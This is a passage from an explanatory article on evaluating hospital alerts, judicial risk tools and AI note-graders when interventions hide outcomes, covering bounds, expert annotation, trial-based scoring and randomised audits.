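| Strict judge | 600 | 60 | 400 |

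An evaluator can use these cases to compare an algorithm with the strict judge. The algorithm ranks the 900 people the lenient judge released by risk, and the evaluator removes the 300 riskiest. If 45 of the remaining 600 reoffended, the algorithm did better than the strict judge, who also released 600 people, 60 of whom reoffended.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind this kind of comparison. The judge a defendant gets must be unrelated to how risky the defendant is, and must affect the recorded outcome only through the decision to release or detain. Courts that assign cases by lot may come close to meeting these assumptions. Comparing doctors who follow most alerts with doctors who dismiss them would be harder, because the two groups may also differ in how well they treat patients.

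Estimating how many of all the defendants would reoffend if released takes a stronger assumption. With two judges, the formula that Chen, Li and Mao use becomes

share who would reoffend = difference in the share released who then reoffended ÷ difference in the share released,

with both shares taken out of all 1,000 defendants. In the example, this gives (13.5% − 6%) ÷ (90% − 60%) = 25%. But that is impossible. Even if all 100 people whom the lenient judge detained would have reoffended, the total would be only 235 out of 1,000, or 23.5%.

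The formula fails in this example because it assumes, roughly, that the unrecorded traits on which judges disagree are unrelated to the risk of reoffending. The extra people the lenient judge released were riskier than average. Chen, Li and Mao themselves consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong.

### Bounds and expert guesses

An evaluator who rejects that assumption can still calculate limits on the share of defendants who would reoffend. Of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants, 135 are known to have reoffended and 100 have unknown outcomes, so the share is between 13.5% and 23.5%. The strict judge's cases alone would give a range of 6% to 46%.

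The invented hospital can do the same. Suppose 200 flagged patients got treatment because of the alert and stayed well. Without the treatment, anywhere from none to all of them might have deteriorated. If the treatment never causes deterioration, the alert's true precision is between 14% and 34%.

Wide limits can sometimes settle a decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies algorithms that should be accurate for two groups of people and treat the groups similarly. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, the known outcomes can be enough to show that an existing algorithm is not among the best possible compromises. Liu, Molinari and Velez can then construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. To get exact figures instead of limits,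 they have to assume that people with the same recorded characteristics are alike whether or not their outcomes are known.

A hospital can also ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used records of 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, mostly because doctors had withdrawn life support or another condition had killed them first. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

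Shen and colleagues compared several prediction models on patients whose outcomes were known and patients whose outcomes were not. Models that ranked the first group about equally well could give very different probabilities for the second. An evaluator who looked only at known outcomes would have missed these differences, even though the second group made up 57% of all patients. Adjusting their own model to agree more with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes.

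Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as imperfect evidence. That is wise, because the experts may share the beliefs that led doctors to withdraw treatment. If doctors are too pessimistic about some type of patient, a model could agree with every expert and still be wrong about those patients.

### Scoring a model with both arms of a trial

A randomised trial provides a control group of patients whose outcomes the intervention did not change. If the invented hospital hid some alerts at random, about 18% of the patients with hidden alerts would deteriorate, which is the model's true precision. Evaluators usually score the model on the control group alone, which wastes the data from everyone else in an expensive trial.

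Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, found a way to use both groups. They first use the control group to estimate each patient's risk without the intervention, then apply those estimates to the treated group. A treated patient with an estimated risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of a patient who would have had the outcome and 0.7 of one who would not. A second calculation starts from what actually happened to the treated patients and corrects it for the estimated effect of the intervention on each kind of patient. They average the AUROCs from the two calculations and combine the result with the control group's:

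AUROC = (1 − π) × AUROC in the control group + π × corrected AUROC in the treated group,

where π is the probability of being assigned to the treated group.

A test of this method used a trial at Michigan Medicine, which randomised 1,518 discharged patients to get a follow-up phone call or not. The hospital wanted to know whether a new model from Epic predicted readmission better than LACE, the index it already used. An evaluator using only the control group would need more than 1,000 patients in the trial, 423 of them controls, for an 80% chance of detecting Epic's advantage. This method needed only 200 patients in total for the same chance.

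That is a large gain, but statistical power alone doesn't show that a method is accurate. Averaging the two groups' AUROCs without correction needed only about 500 patients, but it is biased. With 200 patients, everyone's risk has to be estimated from only about 84 controls, and errors in those estimates affect the final score. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens advise checking the estimates rigorously first, but in their simulations the method still beat using controls alone for most models even when the estimates were poor.

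### Auditing a random share of decisions

After a trial ends, no new patients join its control group, and the AI or the patient population may change. A hospital can keep a small control group by continuing to hide a few alerts at random. It can also have clinicians review a random sample of unflagged patients, as it would when looking for missed cases.

The hospital will probably want to audit some kinds of cases more heavily than others, so it should record the probability with which it selected each one. Each audited case then counts as 1 ÷ that probability. In this invented example, the hospital hides fewer of the alerts with the highest scores because those patients are in the most danger:

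| Invented audit | Cases | Chance of selection | Audited | Deteriorated | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring alerts, hidden | 200 | 5% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Other alerts, hidden | 800 | 10% | 80 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Unflagged stays, reviewed | 9,000 | 10% | 900 | 12 | 10 | 120 |

The estimated precision is 180 out of 1,000, or 18%, and the estimated sensitivity is 180 out of 300, or 60%. Both estimates match the true figures, unlike those calculated from the hospital's ordinary records. Without the weights, precision would appear to be 13 out of 90, or 14%, because the audit included relatively few of the highest-scoring patients.

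With so few hidden alerts, the 95% range for precision is about 10% to 26%. Ten such audits, covering 100,000 stays and 900 hidden alerts, would narrow it to about 15% to 21%.

Auditing only borderline cases, where a mistake seems most likely, can leave mistakes in the other cases undetected. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows how this can happen. Companies that build products on large language models often test a change on stored tasks before releasing it. If the test result is good enough, a company may skip the randomised experiment on real users (an A/B test) and run one only when the result is unclear. It then stops learning whether the changes with the best test results help users.

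Schultzberg simulated a company that considered 150 changes in each period and released about 19 of them on test results alone. Partway through, high test scores stopped meaning that users benefited. The share of these releases that failed to help users, or harmed them, rose to 31%, although the company's rule was meant to keep it below 10%. Monitoring the A/B tests of unclear cases detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs. When the company also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released without one, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four periods. This cut the number of bad releases after the problem began from 59 to 23 per run.

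An audit rate of 40% is high. A lower rate would work in principle, but it would take longer to reveal a problem. The high rate has fairly little downside in this setting, because the company can release the change to most users while a small group keeps the old version.

### When another AI does the checking

Hospitals increasingly use AI to write notes and a second AI, called a judge, to grade them. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge does more than measure once its scores determine which notes a clinician checks or which version of the software goes live. Suppose a note leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the judge passes it because its criteria don't cover such instructions. If the hospital then keeps whichever version of the note-writing software scores highest,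 the omission may become more common while the scores improve.

Clinicians who review only the notes that the judge flags will never find the unsafe notes it passes. High agreement between the judge and clinicians doesn't rule out such misses either. In an example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, five of 100 notes are unsafe, and two judges each agree with clinicians on 95 of the 100. One judge catches all five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, while the other passes every note.

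Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review random samples of the notes the judge accepted and of those it rejected, without knowing its verdicts. Reviewers who saw the verdicts might repeat the judge's mistakes. In a study the paper cites, wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms. The paper says the feasibility and benefits of its proposed evidence requirements still need testing.

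### What an audit costs

The main burden of reviewing charts is time, about 300 hours for the 900 unflagged stays. Hiding alerts takes almost no time, but patients can die as a result. If the invented alert prevents a net 6 deaths per 1,000 alerts, hiding 900 of them over ten audits would lead to about five extra deaths. Few hospitals would accept those deaths to learn whether precision is 14% or 18%.

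A hospital that has never tested its alert has a much better case for hiding some of the alerts than one whose good trial has found a clear benefit. After such a trial, the hospital should usually have clinicians re-review a random sample of alerts instead. Reviewing 90 alerts would take about 30 hours and wouldn't put any patient at risk, but the reviewers could only estimate what would have happened without treatment.

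Withholding an intervention is also unacceptable when the likely harm is severe and immediate, as with automatic emergency braking or credible threats of violence. Even switching off an AI judge temporarily can be dangerous if the judge blocks unsafe advice or sends urgent cases to a doctor, so Abou Mrad and colleagues say a hospital should check its fallback before release.

A compromise is to hide only alerts just above the threshold and always show the rest. The hospital would learn how well the alert works for borderline patients. It would still have to rely on reviewers' judgement for the patients in the most danger, because weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of being hidden.
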